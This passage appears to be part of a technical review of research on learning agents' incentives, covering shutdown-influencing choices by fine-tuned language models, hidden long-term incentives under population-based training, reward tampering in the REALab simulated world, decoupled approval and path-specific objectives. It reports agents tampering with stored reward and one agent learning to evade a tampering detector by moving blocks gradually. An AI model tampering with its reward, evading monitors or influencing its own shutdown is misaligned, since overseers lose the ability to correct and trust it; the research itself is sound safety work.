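Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned four language models of 8 to 20 billion parameters with the same reward, then tested whether the models would choose lower-quality work to influence their shutdown. In one test question, a model can leave its shutdown time to chance, with an expected score of 5.1 for its work, or make a later shutdown more likely, which lowers the quality of the work at either shutdown time but raises the expected score to 5.5. Compared with fine-tuning on an ordinary reward, the new reward lowered the share of answers that chose lower-quality work to influence shutdown by 5 to 20 percentage points,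 depending on the model. These figures replace earlier ones that Cullen and colleagues withdrew after finding that the order of the answer options had partly caused the results.

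## Short-sighted learners that pursue a long-term incentive

The diagram for a myopic learner (discount factor of zero) has no path from an action to later rewards, so it implies that the learner has no incentive to influence them. This makes myopia attractive as a safety measure, and *MONA* (2025) still bases a training method on it. Krueger and colleagues tested whether learners that should be myopic actually are.

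They looked at one kind of long-term gain, which they named *auto-induced distributional shift*. This is a change in the distribution of an algorithm's inputs caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. If a crash-prediction system has seen only summer data, snow is a distributional shift, but not one the system caused. A system that recommends articles can cause a shift by driving some of its users away or by changing what the remaining users like to click. Either change may make clicks easier to predict, which raises the system's accuracy without making it better at its job. Other shifts of this kind are welcome, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts.

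The most closely related field studies *performative prediction*, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes as a distribution shift in response to the deployment of a predictive model. Researchers in that field look for models that do well on the distribution they bring about, whereas Krueger and colleagues want a learner that does not use its influence on the distribution, even when using it would raise its score. They consider it intractable in real settings to attach a suitable reward or penalty to every way of influencing users. A myopic learner should not need these rewards and penalties, because a shift in its inputs can help only at later steps, which do not count toward its objective.

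### A prediction that pays off one step later

The first unit test is a supervised-learning problem. At each step the learner predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂, with no information about their values. Both come from normal distributions with mean 0. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is σ² when a hidden state s is 1, and 0 when s is 0. The loss is the squared error, so the best prediction at any step is 0 for both numbers.

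The learner controls the hidden state through its second prediction. If it predicts more than 0.5 for y₂, then s is 0 at the next step, and otherwise s is 1. Predicting m for y₂ gives an expected squared error of 1 + m², so a prediction just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the loss now and removes σ² from the loss at the next step. A learner with discount factor γ should pay this price whenever

$$\gamma\sigma^2 > 0.25$$

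With σ = 1, for example, a learner that always predicts 0 has an average loss of 2 per step, while one that always predicts just over 0.5 for y₂ has an average loss of 1.25. A myopic learner predicts 0 because it compares only the losses on the second target, which are 1 for predicting 0 and 1.25 for predicting just over 0.5.

### A game against one's own last move

The second test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Here the agent plays against its own previous action, for these rewards:

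| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating in either row, but it also puts the agent in the top row at the next step, where every reward is lower by 1. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile when γ exceeds 1/2. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −1/2.

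A myopic agent should defect, so cooperating counts as failure in this test. An agent that cooperates gives up immediate reward to put its environment into a state that will give it more reward later, as a recommender would if it showed worse articles at first to get more predictable users.

The agent does not observe its previous action, and its policy is a single number, the probability of defecting. It learns by REINFORCE with γ = 0. Krueger and colleagues count it as failing if it cooperates more often than it defects. They also ran versions in which cooperating leaves the immediate reward unchanged or raises it, as baselines for distinguishing a real tendency to cooperate from noise.

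### An outer loop that selects learners

The plain learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, an idea raised in an earlier workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues. The outer loop was population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it ranks them by performance, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and slightly changes each learner's hyperparameters at random (settings of the learning algorithm, in this case only the learning rate). The copies also include everything the learner has learned, so the outer loop selects policies as well as settings. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, describe the method as popular among reinforcement-learning practitioners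 and found that this copying can greatly improve performance even without tuning hyperparameters.

The unit tests measured performance only by the loss or reward on the last step of the interval, so neither loop of population-based training added up rewards over time. Learners in large populations still often failed both tests. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents in the game, and cooperation was more common with larger populations and shorter intervals.

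The reward on the last step depends on what the agent did one step earlier. If an agent defects with probability q at every step, its expected reward on the last step is

$$(1-q) - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) - \tfrac{1}{2} = -\tfrac{q}{2}$$

so agents that cooperate more tend to rank higher. In the supervised test, a learner that keeps its second prediction just above 0.5 has an expected loss of 1.25 on the last step, against 1 + σ² for a learner that keeps it at 0. Work on performative prediction has a name for this situation. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) calls it slow deployment when a model faces its test in an environment that has already adapted to it.

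Selection thus favours cooperation, while each agent's own updates push it towards defection. Short intervals between selection steps strengthen the effect of selection, because the updates have less time to undo it. Large populations are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent for the outer loop to copy. The supervised learner's learning rate may matter for a similar reason, since larger rates make its predictions fluctuate more and so give selection more variation to act on. The paper gives this rate as 0.001 in its description of the test, but reports initial rates between 0.01 and 1 with the results.

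Doulazmi and colleagues found that frequent selection makes population-based training greedy, meaning that it favours quick improvements and can eventually fall behind a random search. This does not contradict the unit tests, because Doulazmi and colleagues studied progress over a whole training run and let learners train for at least a million steps between selections. In the unit tests, the benefit arrives after one step, so even a short interval between selections is usually long enough for it to count.

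### Selection after every step

At T = 1, however, the outer loop ranks the agents after each step, before the latest action has affected the next reward. Population-based training still led to cooperation, so Krueger and colleagues proposed two mechanisms. An outer loop can optimize over a longer time than the inner one, and it can exploit a correlation between an agent's policy and its current state. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated at the last step too, so it is probably in the better row of the table.

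They illustrate the correlation with five agents that always cooperate, until agent 1 switches to defecting. It earns 1/2 while the others earn 0, and the outer loop copies it over agent 2. At the next step agent 2 earns 1/2, agent 1 earns −1/2, and the outer loop copies agent 2 over agent 1. Krueger and colleagues write that the cycle then repeats. But if one follows the payoff table further, with no other changes to the policies, defection dies out:

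| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3–5 | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | 1 over 2 |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 2 over 1, no change |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 3 over 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 3 over 1, no change |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 3 over 2 |
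| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | 3 over 2, no change |

From step 6 onward, all five agents cooperate again, and from step 7 they all earn 0. This fits the persistent cooperation in the experiments better than a repeating cycle would.

Two control experiments tested the mechanisms separately. To test the longer time-scale, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE learner, which adjusted the policy to raise the sum of rewards over the last T steps. The agents failed only when T was greater than 1. This is plausible because, from the same starting state, cooperating for T steps earns (T − 2)/2 more than defecting for T steps, a difference of −1/2 for T = 1, 0 for T = 2 and 4 for T = 10.

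The control for correlation used no outer loop at all.

### Q-learning with a discount factor of zero

When γ = 0, the term for future value disappears from the Q-learning update, and the estimate for an action becomes an average of the rewards that have followed it. The agent in the game cannot see its state, so it keeps two averages, one for defecting and one for cooperating. In this experiment, it took a random action 10% of the time and otherwise took the action with the higher average. Half of the random actions were the one with the lower average, so the agent took that action 5% of the time.

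If both states were equally likely, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the agent would defect. But the agent's own habits determine how often it is in each state. For an agent that keeps to one preference, the expected rewards are:

| Preferred action | Reward for defecting | Reward for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.45 | −0.95 |
| Cooperate | 0.45 | −0.05 |

A preference for defecting reinforces itself, because defecting then averages −0.45 and cooperating averages −0.95. If the agent instead prefers cooperating, its occasional defections would average 0.45, so it should soon come to prefer defecting. Yet in three of the five runs shown in the main text, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

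The reason is that defecting's average rests on few results and drops quickly once the agent starts to defect repeatedly. Suppose the agent has cooperated 100 times for a total of −5 and defected 10 times for a total of −1. It prefers to cooperate, and then happens to explore:

| Action | Reward | Average for cooperating | Average for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before exploring | | −0.050 | −0.100 |
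| Defect, at random | 1/2 | −0.050 | −0.045 |
| Defect, by preference | −1/2 | −0.050 | −0.083 |
| Cooperate, by preference | −1 | −0.059 | −0.083 |
| Cooperate, by preference | 0 | −0.059 | −0.083 |

When the agent first defects, it benefits from the cooperative state, which makes defecting look better. Its next defection earns less as a result, and this one result brings the average for defecting back down. Returning to cooperation lowers the agent's reward by 1, but that hardly changes an average over 100 results. The average for defecting therefore never stays high long enough for defection to become the agent's usual choice.

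If the agent had cooperated only five times before, with the same average, the −1 would have lowered that average to about −0.21, and the agent would have gone back to defecting. Such early accidents may explain why some runs ended in cooperation and others in defection.

In the runs that failed, both averages hovered around −0.07, which agrees with the observed behaviour. An average of −0.07 for cooperating means that 7% of cooperative moves came straight after a defection. The same average for defecting means that 43% of defections came straight after a cooperative move, since 0.43 × 1/2 − 0.57 × 1/2 = −0.07. The agent must switch about equally often in each direction, so it cooperates about 0.43/(0.43 + 0.07) = 86% of the time.

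The failure is less common than it appears from the five runs. In the full set of 30, which includes those five, 10 agents failed. To produce the failure, Krueger and colleagues had to give every agent a made-up memory of earning −1/2 by defecting and a first state in which it had supposedly just cooperated. Without this kind of start, the agent always learned to defect. The cooperation persisted when they extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, but they have not proved that it lasts indefinitely.

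A later theoretical result fits this pattern. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarizes 2021 work by Bell and colleagues on environments where rewards can depend directly on the agent's policy. In these environments, agents that learn action values can converge only to ratifiable policies, roughly those that still look best once the agent follows them. Steady cooperation is not ratifiable in this game, and the failing agents kept switching instead of settling on it. The match is inexact because the reward here depends on the agent's last action, not directly on its policy, but the difference is small for an agent that cannot see its last action.

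### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is *context swapping*. It places N learners in N copies of the environment and moves each learner to the next copy after every step, so each one starts from the state another learner left. Cooperating still lowers a learner's reward by 1/2, but the benefit of 1 goes to a competitor, so the cooperator ranks lower. In the diagram, swapping removes the arrow from a learner's action to its own next state.

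Context swapping brought failures close to the level of the plain learners in both unit tests, and none of the Q-learning agents ended up mostly cooperating. The main exception was a population of ten with T = 1, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Krueger and colleagues do not explain this result. The method also requires copies that do not influence one another, and it failed in the same paper's simulated news recommender, where the copies diverge.

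### The objective on paper and the objective in training

Krueger and colleagues built the game and knew every causal link in it, so the graph of the game was correct in all these experiments. The prediction failed because the algorithms did not optimize the objective that the discount factor of zero seemed to give them.

With population-based training, that objective describes only the inner loop. If one counts the whole training process as the agent, as Kenton and colleagues recommend, the decision includes which policies to keep. A policy that survives for more than one step shapes the state in which the outer loop next evaluates it:

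policy → last action → current state → current reward

A diagram of the whole process contains this path, so it allows the incentive that the diagram of the inner loop rules out. *Scheming AIs* (2023) makes a related distinction between the *intuitive* episode, the stretch of time a designer chooses to call an episode, and the *incentivized* episode, the stretch over which training actively punishes a model for not optimizing. In the unit tests, the designer might call a single step an episode, but the outer loop penalizes agents that neglect the next step.

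Q-learning failed even without an outer loop. The current action cannot affect the current state, and the diagram has no arrow between them. But the agent's estimates influenced both its last and current actions, so the current action was correlated with the state, and Q-learning treated this correlation as an effect of the action. Q-learning's convergence guarantee assumes that the agent observes the state, so it does not apply here. An agent that could see its last action would keep separate averages for the two rows of the payoff table and learn to defect in both.

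These results show that it is risky to infer an incentive from a setting such as γ = 0. They do not count against the path criterion, because it was applied to the wrong objective.

### Selection loops around chatbots

Developers of commercial chatbots now run outer loops too, with real users as the environment. They typically use A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a system and compare the results. *SAGE* (2026) describes a loop for improving a chatbot's prompt, the instructions that shape its replies. An automated process proposes up to three new prompts, and each is tested against the current one for about 48 hours. The prompt that brings the most users back the next day becomes the standard, provided it passes checks for safety and sycophancy. A prompt can therefore be selected because of how it changes users' habits, even if it was not written to change them.

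*SAGE* assigns users to prompts in a way that partly resembles context swapping. It assigns them afresh each round, so a prompt does not keep the users it has influenced from one round to the next. But within a round, each user stays with the same prompt, and the prompt gets credit for any influence that shows within two days.

*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) analyses how such influence affects A/B tests. What users ask depends on the answers they have had before, so each model partly determines the questions it is tested on. The paper attributes both reward hacking and novelty effects to this mechanism. But a fair test can also require users to adapt, because they may have learned not to ask for things the old model did badly, and a better model will show its advantage only once they start asking again.

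Some evidence suggests that selection by user response can favour the wrong version. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a production test that compared three variants of a model by how often users reacted to a message with a heart. The variant trained hardest for this reaction received 28% more hearts than the baseline, so selection by hearts would have chosen it, but it was also the only variant with visible reward hacking. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a case where the outer loop's A/B test was a better guide than the inner measure, a reward model trained on user traffic. One version of a social chatbot won more than 70% of comparisons according to the reward model, but engagement fell in the live test, which showed overfitting that the reward model had not detected.

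Neither result shows that a model gained by changing its users, which is what the unit tests measure. Engagement figures alone are unlikely to settle the matter. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) measures whether a user returns within six hours, and notes that this does not distinguish users who return because the assistant was useful from users who return because it was not. A more direct test, borrowing from context swapping, would run the same comparison twice, once with users who stay with one version and once with users who change versions after every conversation. If a version's lead shrank in the second test, part of that lead probably came from the version's lasting effect on its users, although that effect could be either useful learning or manipulation.

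Outer loops may also act more directly on the models' parameters. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to fine-tune every parameter of language models with billions of parameters, which many researchers had thought impractical. They report less reward hacking than with reinforcement learning. That is encouraging, but a method that is less prone to exploiting flaws in a fixed scoring rule can still favour models that influence their own later inputs.

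## Agents that can move the objects storing their reward

In the experiments described so far, the experimenters wrote the unwanted behaviour into the rules as a special move, such as stepping on a button or making a prediction above 0.5. A robot would more likely tamper with its reward through ordinary physical actions, because some physical object has to store the reward and the robot may be able to reach it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world, built by DeepMind researchers to study tampering, where the agent can reach the objects that store its reward.

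The agent controls a figure that walks around and collects apples for a fixed time. The simulator writes the reward to a *register*, a pair of blocks in the same world as the apples, and the learning algorithm reads it from the distance between them. The agent can push, carry and throw the blocks, so it can change the reading. Moving the offset block makes the reading wrong for one step, while moving the base block makes it wrong at every later step. The code contains no separate action for tampering and no bonus for it.

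When Kumar, Uesato and colleagues shared drafts of this work on the forum LessWrong, they wrote that the remark "but the agent maximized its given reward function" typically assumes the wrong framing. The framing is wrong in REALab because, once the agent moves the blocks, the values it reads off them no longer match the correct values that the designer's reward function still produces.

### Feedback that the agent can corrupt

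The underlying model is the *corrupt-feedback decision process*, which adds two things to an ordinary Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action a in state s and also submits a query k. The user answers the query with true feedback δ(s, k). The agent then arrives in the next state s′, where it observes

$$\tilde d = c(s', k, \delta(s,k))$$

The corruption function c turns true feedback into observed feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the query is always the action the agent has just taken, and δ is the reward function. The agent's action influences s′, so it can influence the corruption.

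No algorithm can learn under every possible c. If c always returns the same number, for instance, the user's preferences never reach the agent. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, therefore assume *additive query-independent corruption*:

$$c(s', k, d) = d + c_{s'}$$

Each state adds a fixed amount to the feedback, whatever the agent asked about. A button that adds 10 to every score fits this assumption.

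In their method, the user gives feedback as *approval*, a score for how good an action is given its long-term consequences. Because the score already accounts for the future, the agent can be myopic and choose the action with the highest approval. The user must therefore foresee the consequences, and the theory assumes that the user judges actions correctly.

### Why a separate query cancels the corruption

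An example in the paper's appendix has two actions, here called working and tampering. The user's approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives at that step. An agent that receives feedback on its own actions observes 1 when it works and 10 when it tampers, so it learns to tamper. Making the agent myopic doesn't prevent this, because tampering raises the feedback in the same step.

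In *decoupled approval*, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one and asks for feedback on the other. It then updates its policy only for the action it asked about. If it tampers with probability p, the average feedback is 1 + 10p when it asks about working and 10p when it asks about tampering, so working averages 1 more for any value of p.

For policy-gradient methods, the general argument takes a few lines. Each update changes the policy's parameters θ by

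$$\alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

where the gradient points in the direction that makes k more likely. Under additive query-independent corruption, the average update, leaving out the constant α, is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)]$$

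The corruption term splits into a product of two averages because the corruption depends on the action taken, and the agent drew the query independently of that action. The last factor is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] = \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(k \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(k \mid s)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

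Probabilities sum to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount. The remaining update is the one the agent would make if nobody had corrupted the feedback.

In the two-action example, suppose the agent currently tampers half the time and has a single parameter that raises the probability of tampering. The gradient is then +1/2 for a query about tampering and −1/2 for a query about working. The four combinations of action and query are equally likely:

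| Action taken | Action queried | Observed feedback | Push towards tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 | +5 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 | −5.5 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Work | Work | 1 | −0.5 |

The decoupled agent's average push is −0.25, so it learns to work. An agent that always asks about its own action sees only the first and last rows, and its average push is +2.25. The corruption adds noise to the decoupled agent's updates, some of which are more than twenty times as large as the average, but it does not bias them.

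One can also read this off a causal influence diagram. For an agent that gets feedback on its own actions, there is a path

action → position of the blocks → observed feedback

With decoupling, training optimizes the query decision, and no arrow in the diagram leads from the query to the blocks. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) therefore treats decoupled approval as one of several methods that leave a causal path out of the objective.

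### Why Q-learning needs a correction

Uesato and colleagues also built a decoupled version of Q-learning. The obvious version moves the estimate for the queried action towards the observed feedback. In the two-action example, this version usually learns to tamper, even though the query cannot affect the corruption.

The cause is similar to the one that made myopic Q-learning cooperate in Krueger and colleagues' game. The agent's current estimates determine both which action it takes and which it asks about. While it prefers tampering, almost all its feedback is 10 too high, so the estimate for tampering moves towards 10 and the estimate for working towards 11. But the agent rarely asks about working, so that estimate rises slowly. When it passes the estimate for tampering, the agent starts to work and the extra 10 disappears. The agent now asks about working at almost every step and gets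 feedback of 1 each time, so the estimate for working drops sharply. The estimate for tampering stays high because the agent hardly ever asks about it, and the agent soon goes back to tampering.

The remedy is an *importance-sampling correction*, which divides the size of each update by the probability of the query. Rare queries then cause larger updates, so a change in the corruption moves all estimates at the same average rate. Uesato and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the differences between the agent's estimates converge to the differences in true approval.

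Each algorithm ran 100 times on the example, starting from random estimates. With the correction, the estimates favoured working at more than 80% of the steps in 98 runs. This happened in 15 runs without the correction, and in none for Q-learning with feedback on the agent's own action. The uncorrected version did better when its initial estimates made tampering unlikely. The decoupled policy gradient succeeded in 95 runs, and failed only when it initially favoured tampering so strongly that it hardly explored.

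A larger test used 1,000 randomly generated decision processes, each with 10 states and 4 actions. The corruption was larger in scale than the rewards, and the approval came from a Q-learning agent trained without corruption. Uesato and colleagues counted a run as a success if the agent earned more than 80% of the Q-learning agent's true return. The decoupled policy gradient succeeded in all 1,000 processes. The same algorithm with feedback on its own actions succeeded in 35% of them, and on average it received higher observed approval but lower true approval than the decoupled version. Since the corruption satisfied the theorem's assumption by construction, the test mainly confirms that the algorithm works as proved.

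### Unlock Door

The main experiment used a REALab task called Unlock Door. Small apples worth 1 lie in a large room, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a locked door. The agent opens the door by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first.

Uesato and colleagues measured tampering by comparing the feedback the simulator was supposed to write with the feedback the agent read off the blocks. They counted an episode as having tampering if the two values differed by more than 10 at any point. They measured performance by the true reward, whatever kind of feedback the agent had trained on.

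The agents were neural networks, and most trained for about 100 million steps. The standard agent learned from rewards in the usual way and trained three times as long as the others. The approval agents were myopic and received approval for the actions they took. The decoupled agents differed from the approval agents only in that the action they queried for approval was drawn separately from the action they took. Another agent received its reward securely instead of through the blocks.

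| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard RL with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Agent with secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

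The agent with secure reward gains nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% rate measures how often an agent disturbs them by accident while collecting apples. The decoupled policy gradient agent had the same rate, as one would expect if it were indifferent to the blocks.

These figures are averages over only two training runs per agent, each tested on 5,000 episodes. Most agents' tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs. Standard RL's rate varied by 20 points over three runs, which Uesato and colleagues attribute to instability, because tampering had inflated the returns roughly 300-fold. Its 78% rate is still far above that of any approval agent. The tampering rates of the two policy-gradient agents, 18% and 6%, also differ by much more than the reported variation, but their returns of 13.4 and 13.7 are too close to tell apart.

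Decoupled Q-learning's 12% is harder to interpret. Uesato and colleagues suggest the importance-sampling correction may work less well with neural networks. Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind at the time and summarized the paper in his *Alignment Newsletter*, thought the excess could be noise. Two runs are too few to decide between these explanations.

### Tampering only when a block is in the way

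The approval agents without decoupling tampered much less than the standard agent, and in a different way. They collected apples as intended until their route brought them near a register. Then they tampered with it, for example by picking up a block and throwing it, and went back to the apples. They did not go out of their way to reach a block.

This behaviour fits the diagram for a myopic agent. The agent gains from moving a block within reach because the diagram still has a path from the current action through the blocks to the current feedback. The path from the current action to tampering at a later step is gone, so the agent has no reason to walk over to a block. The experiment used nothing like the population-based training of Krueger and colleagues, which could have restored that longer path.

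However, the comparison with standard RL does not isolate the effect of myopia, because the approval agents also received different feedback. They learned from a score that already indicated which action was best for the task, while the standard agent had to learn this from rewards.

Uesato and colleagues expect myopia to be enough when every opportunity to tamper is far from the route the task requires. They doubt that this condition will hold in practice, because people would probably give approval to high-level actions, such as an instruction that a lower-level controller carries out over many steps. With a single such action, an agent could find a register and tamper with it.

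### An agent that learned to get past the detector

Uesato and colleagues used a tampering detector to test a more obvious remedy, recognizing tampering and punishing it. The detector was a neural network trained to tell tampering from honest behaviour using labelled examples from the standard agent and the agent with secure reward. They subtracted a penalty from the reward proportional to the network's estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode when that probability rose above 0.5.

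In a test on a standard agent kept out of its training data, the detector missed none of the episodes with tampering. When it was then added to the agent with secure reward, accidental tampering fell from 6% to 2% and the return stayed high, at 14.4.

But an agent trained against the detector, with its reward stored in the blocks, eventually learned to evade it. The standard agent moved one block to where it wanted it. The new agent turned back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without the detector ending the episode. This behavior appeared later in training than the standard agent's tampering did, so a designer who checked early might have concluded that the detector worked.

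In the diagram, the penalty lowers the value of tampering but leaves the path from action to blocks to observed feedback in place. Tampering that the detector misses still increases the agent's reward, so training pushes the agent to find it. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy a finished system, or combining the detector with an algorithm that does not reward undetected tampering.

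### Where the approval came from

The approval signal in these experiments came from the value network of the agent with secure reward rather than from people. For each queried action, the signal was the network's value for that action minus the average value of all the actions. The approval agents therefore received feedback from an agent that had already learned to do the task well. Results could be much worse with human approval, since a supervisor would have to judge actions that the agent proposes but does not take.

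The network had not learned that the blocks stored reward, so it neither rewarded nor punished tampering as such. Shah thinks the method requires little of a supervisor, who need not recognize tampering, and considers this a merit. For example, if an assistant proposes to overwrite the file that records its user's satisfaction, the supervisor only has to see that this does not help with the assistant's job.

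In Seek-Avoid, a second REALab task, the agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones. Approvers that ignored tampering often disturbed the blocks themselves, and the agents that learned from them did the same. For the reported results, Uesato and colleagues gave the approver a penalty for tampering. All the approval agents then tampered in 1 to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling, compared with 68% for standard RL. The task therefore provides no evidence for decoupling, but it shows that an agent with no incentive to tamper can still do so often if the behaviour its approver favours happens to disturb the blocks.

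Imitation learning has a different problem. Agents trained to copy a demonstrator did well when they received its actions securely, with returns of 14.0 in Unlock Door. When they had to read the actions off the blocks, their returns fell to about a half or a quarter, depending on the method. A slightly misplaced block shifts every reading by the same amount. This doesn't change the ranking of approval scores, but when a reading stands for an action, the shift makes the agent copy the wrong one.

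### Incentives defined by what an algorithm learns

Uesato and colleagues define incentives by the policies a learning algorithm produces, rather than by causal influence diagrams. An algorithm has *aligned convergence incentives* if its policies converge to one that maximizes true approval in every state. It has *aligned update incentives* if, on average, no update lowers the expected true approval in any state.

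They argue that earlier work on tampering mostly takes the agent's utility function as given, as the diagrams do, although it can be hard to tell from an algorithm's code what it optimizes, or whether it optimizes anything. For example, decoupled Q-learning receives the same feedback with and without the correction, and a diagram of a single step shows no path from the query to the blocks in either case, but one version learns to work while the other usually learns to tamper.

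A convergence proof can show that an algorithm optimizes the objective in the diagram, but the proof for Q-learning requires a separate estimate for every state and action. The policy gradient proof shows that the average update is correct, but with neural networks this does not guarantee that training finds the best policy.

### A result that goes beyond the theorem

The theorem's assumption about corruption probably does not hold in REALab. Uesato and colleagues say it fails wherever there are *self-aggrandizing actions*, which raise the feedback for queries about themselves but not for other queries. In REALab, corruption can depend on the query because the agent's queries also pass through a register made of movable objects.

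A change to the two-action example shows how decoupling can fail. Suppose tampering adds 10 to the feedback only when the agent asks about tampering. If the agent tampers with probability p, the average feedback is 10p for a query about tampering and 1 for a query about working. Updates therefore push the agent towards working when p is below 0.1 and towards tampering when p is above 0.1. Decoupling still protects an agent that rarely tampers to begin with, because the feedback goes up only when the agent both tampers and asks about tampering.

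Uesato and colleagues suspect that a guarantee of this kind might hold in REALab, but they have not proved one. The low tampering rates there are so far evidence that decoupling works under wider conditions than the theorem covers. They are a weaker test of the theorem itself, because the failed assumption could have explained a high rate.

Kumar and colleagues consider REALab a valid but incomplete unit test. An algorithm that tampers there has a fault that could matter elsewhere, but one that passes might still tamper where the feedback has a different physical form or the agent is more capable. The researchers also had to place the registers near the apples, which makes an agent more likely to come across a block and discover what moving it does. They therefore still decided how easy tampering would be, even though they did not write a rule for it.

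Shah notes another limit. REALab puts the blocks back in place at the start of each episode, so an agent can tamper by accident, receive no reinforcement for it and carry on learning. An agent that permanently rewrote its reward function would have no correct feedback left to learn from. Removing the incentive to tamper helps when harm would take many small acts of tampering, but it doesn't prevent a single irreversible act during exploration. Shah adds that a system that reasons about its actions before trying them might avoid even the first act if it had no incentive to tamper.

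### A later test that filters experience

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* treated current-reward-function optimization only in theory. An agent of this design judges possible futures by the reward function it has now. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned a version of this design into a working algorithm. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the learner simulates two short training runs, one with the experience and one without it. It scores both resulting policies by its present estimates of reward and value. If the policy trained with the experience scores lower, the learner discards the experience and restarts the episode.

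The tests used four gridworlds and three simulated robotics tasks, with ten training runs for each. One gridworld was a variant of the rocks and diamonds world, with a switch that made rocks appear to be worth +10 instead of −1. In one robotics task, an arm could earn a single bonus of 50 by staying in a small region for 15 consecutive frames. The ordinary learners exploited these opportunities. The filtering learner's final true performance was comparable to that of an agent trained on the intended reward.

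The opportunities for reward hacking were again rules written by the experimenters, unlike the blocks in REALab. The method also has to learn the task from a source that the agent has not corrupted. Decoupled approval uses a supervisor for this, whereas the filtering learner needs a starting set of experiences without reward hacking. For the robotics tasks, random movements were enough because they rarely trigger the bonus. For the gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues collected the experiences in copies of the environment with the opportunity removed, so the designer has to know in advance where it is.

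## Objectives that leave out one causal path: the barging and deception experiments

Decoupled approval stops an agent from gaining by corrupting its feedback. Designers may also want to stop it from gaining reward by influencing other things, such as a user's political opinions. Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed a general method for this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the environment *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence.

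A reward can be hard to write for several reasons. There may be no ethical way to rank a user's possible opinions, or the public may not trust the designers to do it. If the delicate state is the device that computes reward, an agent that alters the device may also remove the penalty for altering it. There may also be legal obstacles, since deliberately moving a share price may be market manipulation. Leaving the delicate state out of the reward function does not solve the problem, because the agent can still gain by influencing that state if it affects something the reward function includes.

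The method removes the agent's reason to influence the delicate state, but the agent may still change it as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also assume *stability*, meaning that side effects on the delicate state are unlikely to be bad. They compare this to software that makes users type out a command before it deletes their code, which prevents accidents but would not stop anyone who wanted to delete it. Finding an ordinary behaviour that damages a system shows that it is unstable, but they consider how to prove stability an open problem.

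*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives an extreme case of influence without an instrumental control incentive. If an objective rewards a policy only for being random, the best policy acts completely at random and does not use anything as a means to higher reward. But if random behaviour happens to change what people want, successful training will still cause that change. The paper therefore defines incentives for influence more broadly, to include this case.

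### How the objective works

In the general graph, the state at each step has a delicate part Z and an ordinary part S. An action affects both parts at the next step, each part can affect the other one step later, and both affect reward. There is therefore a path action → Z → reward, and the graph admits an incentive over Z. The path-specific objective removes this incentive in three steps:

1. Cut the arrows that lead into later values of Z from actions and from S. Cutting only the arrows from actions would leave a longer path, action → S → Z → reward.
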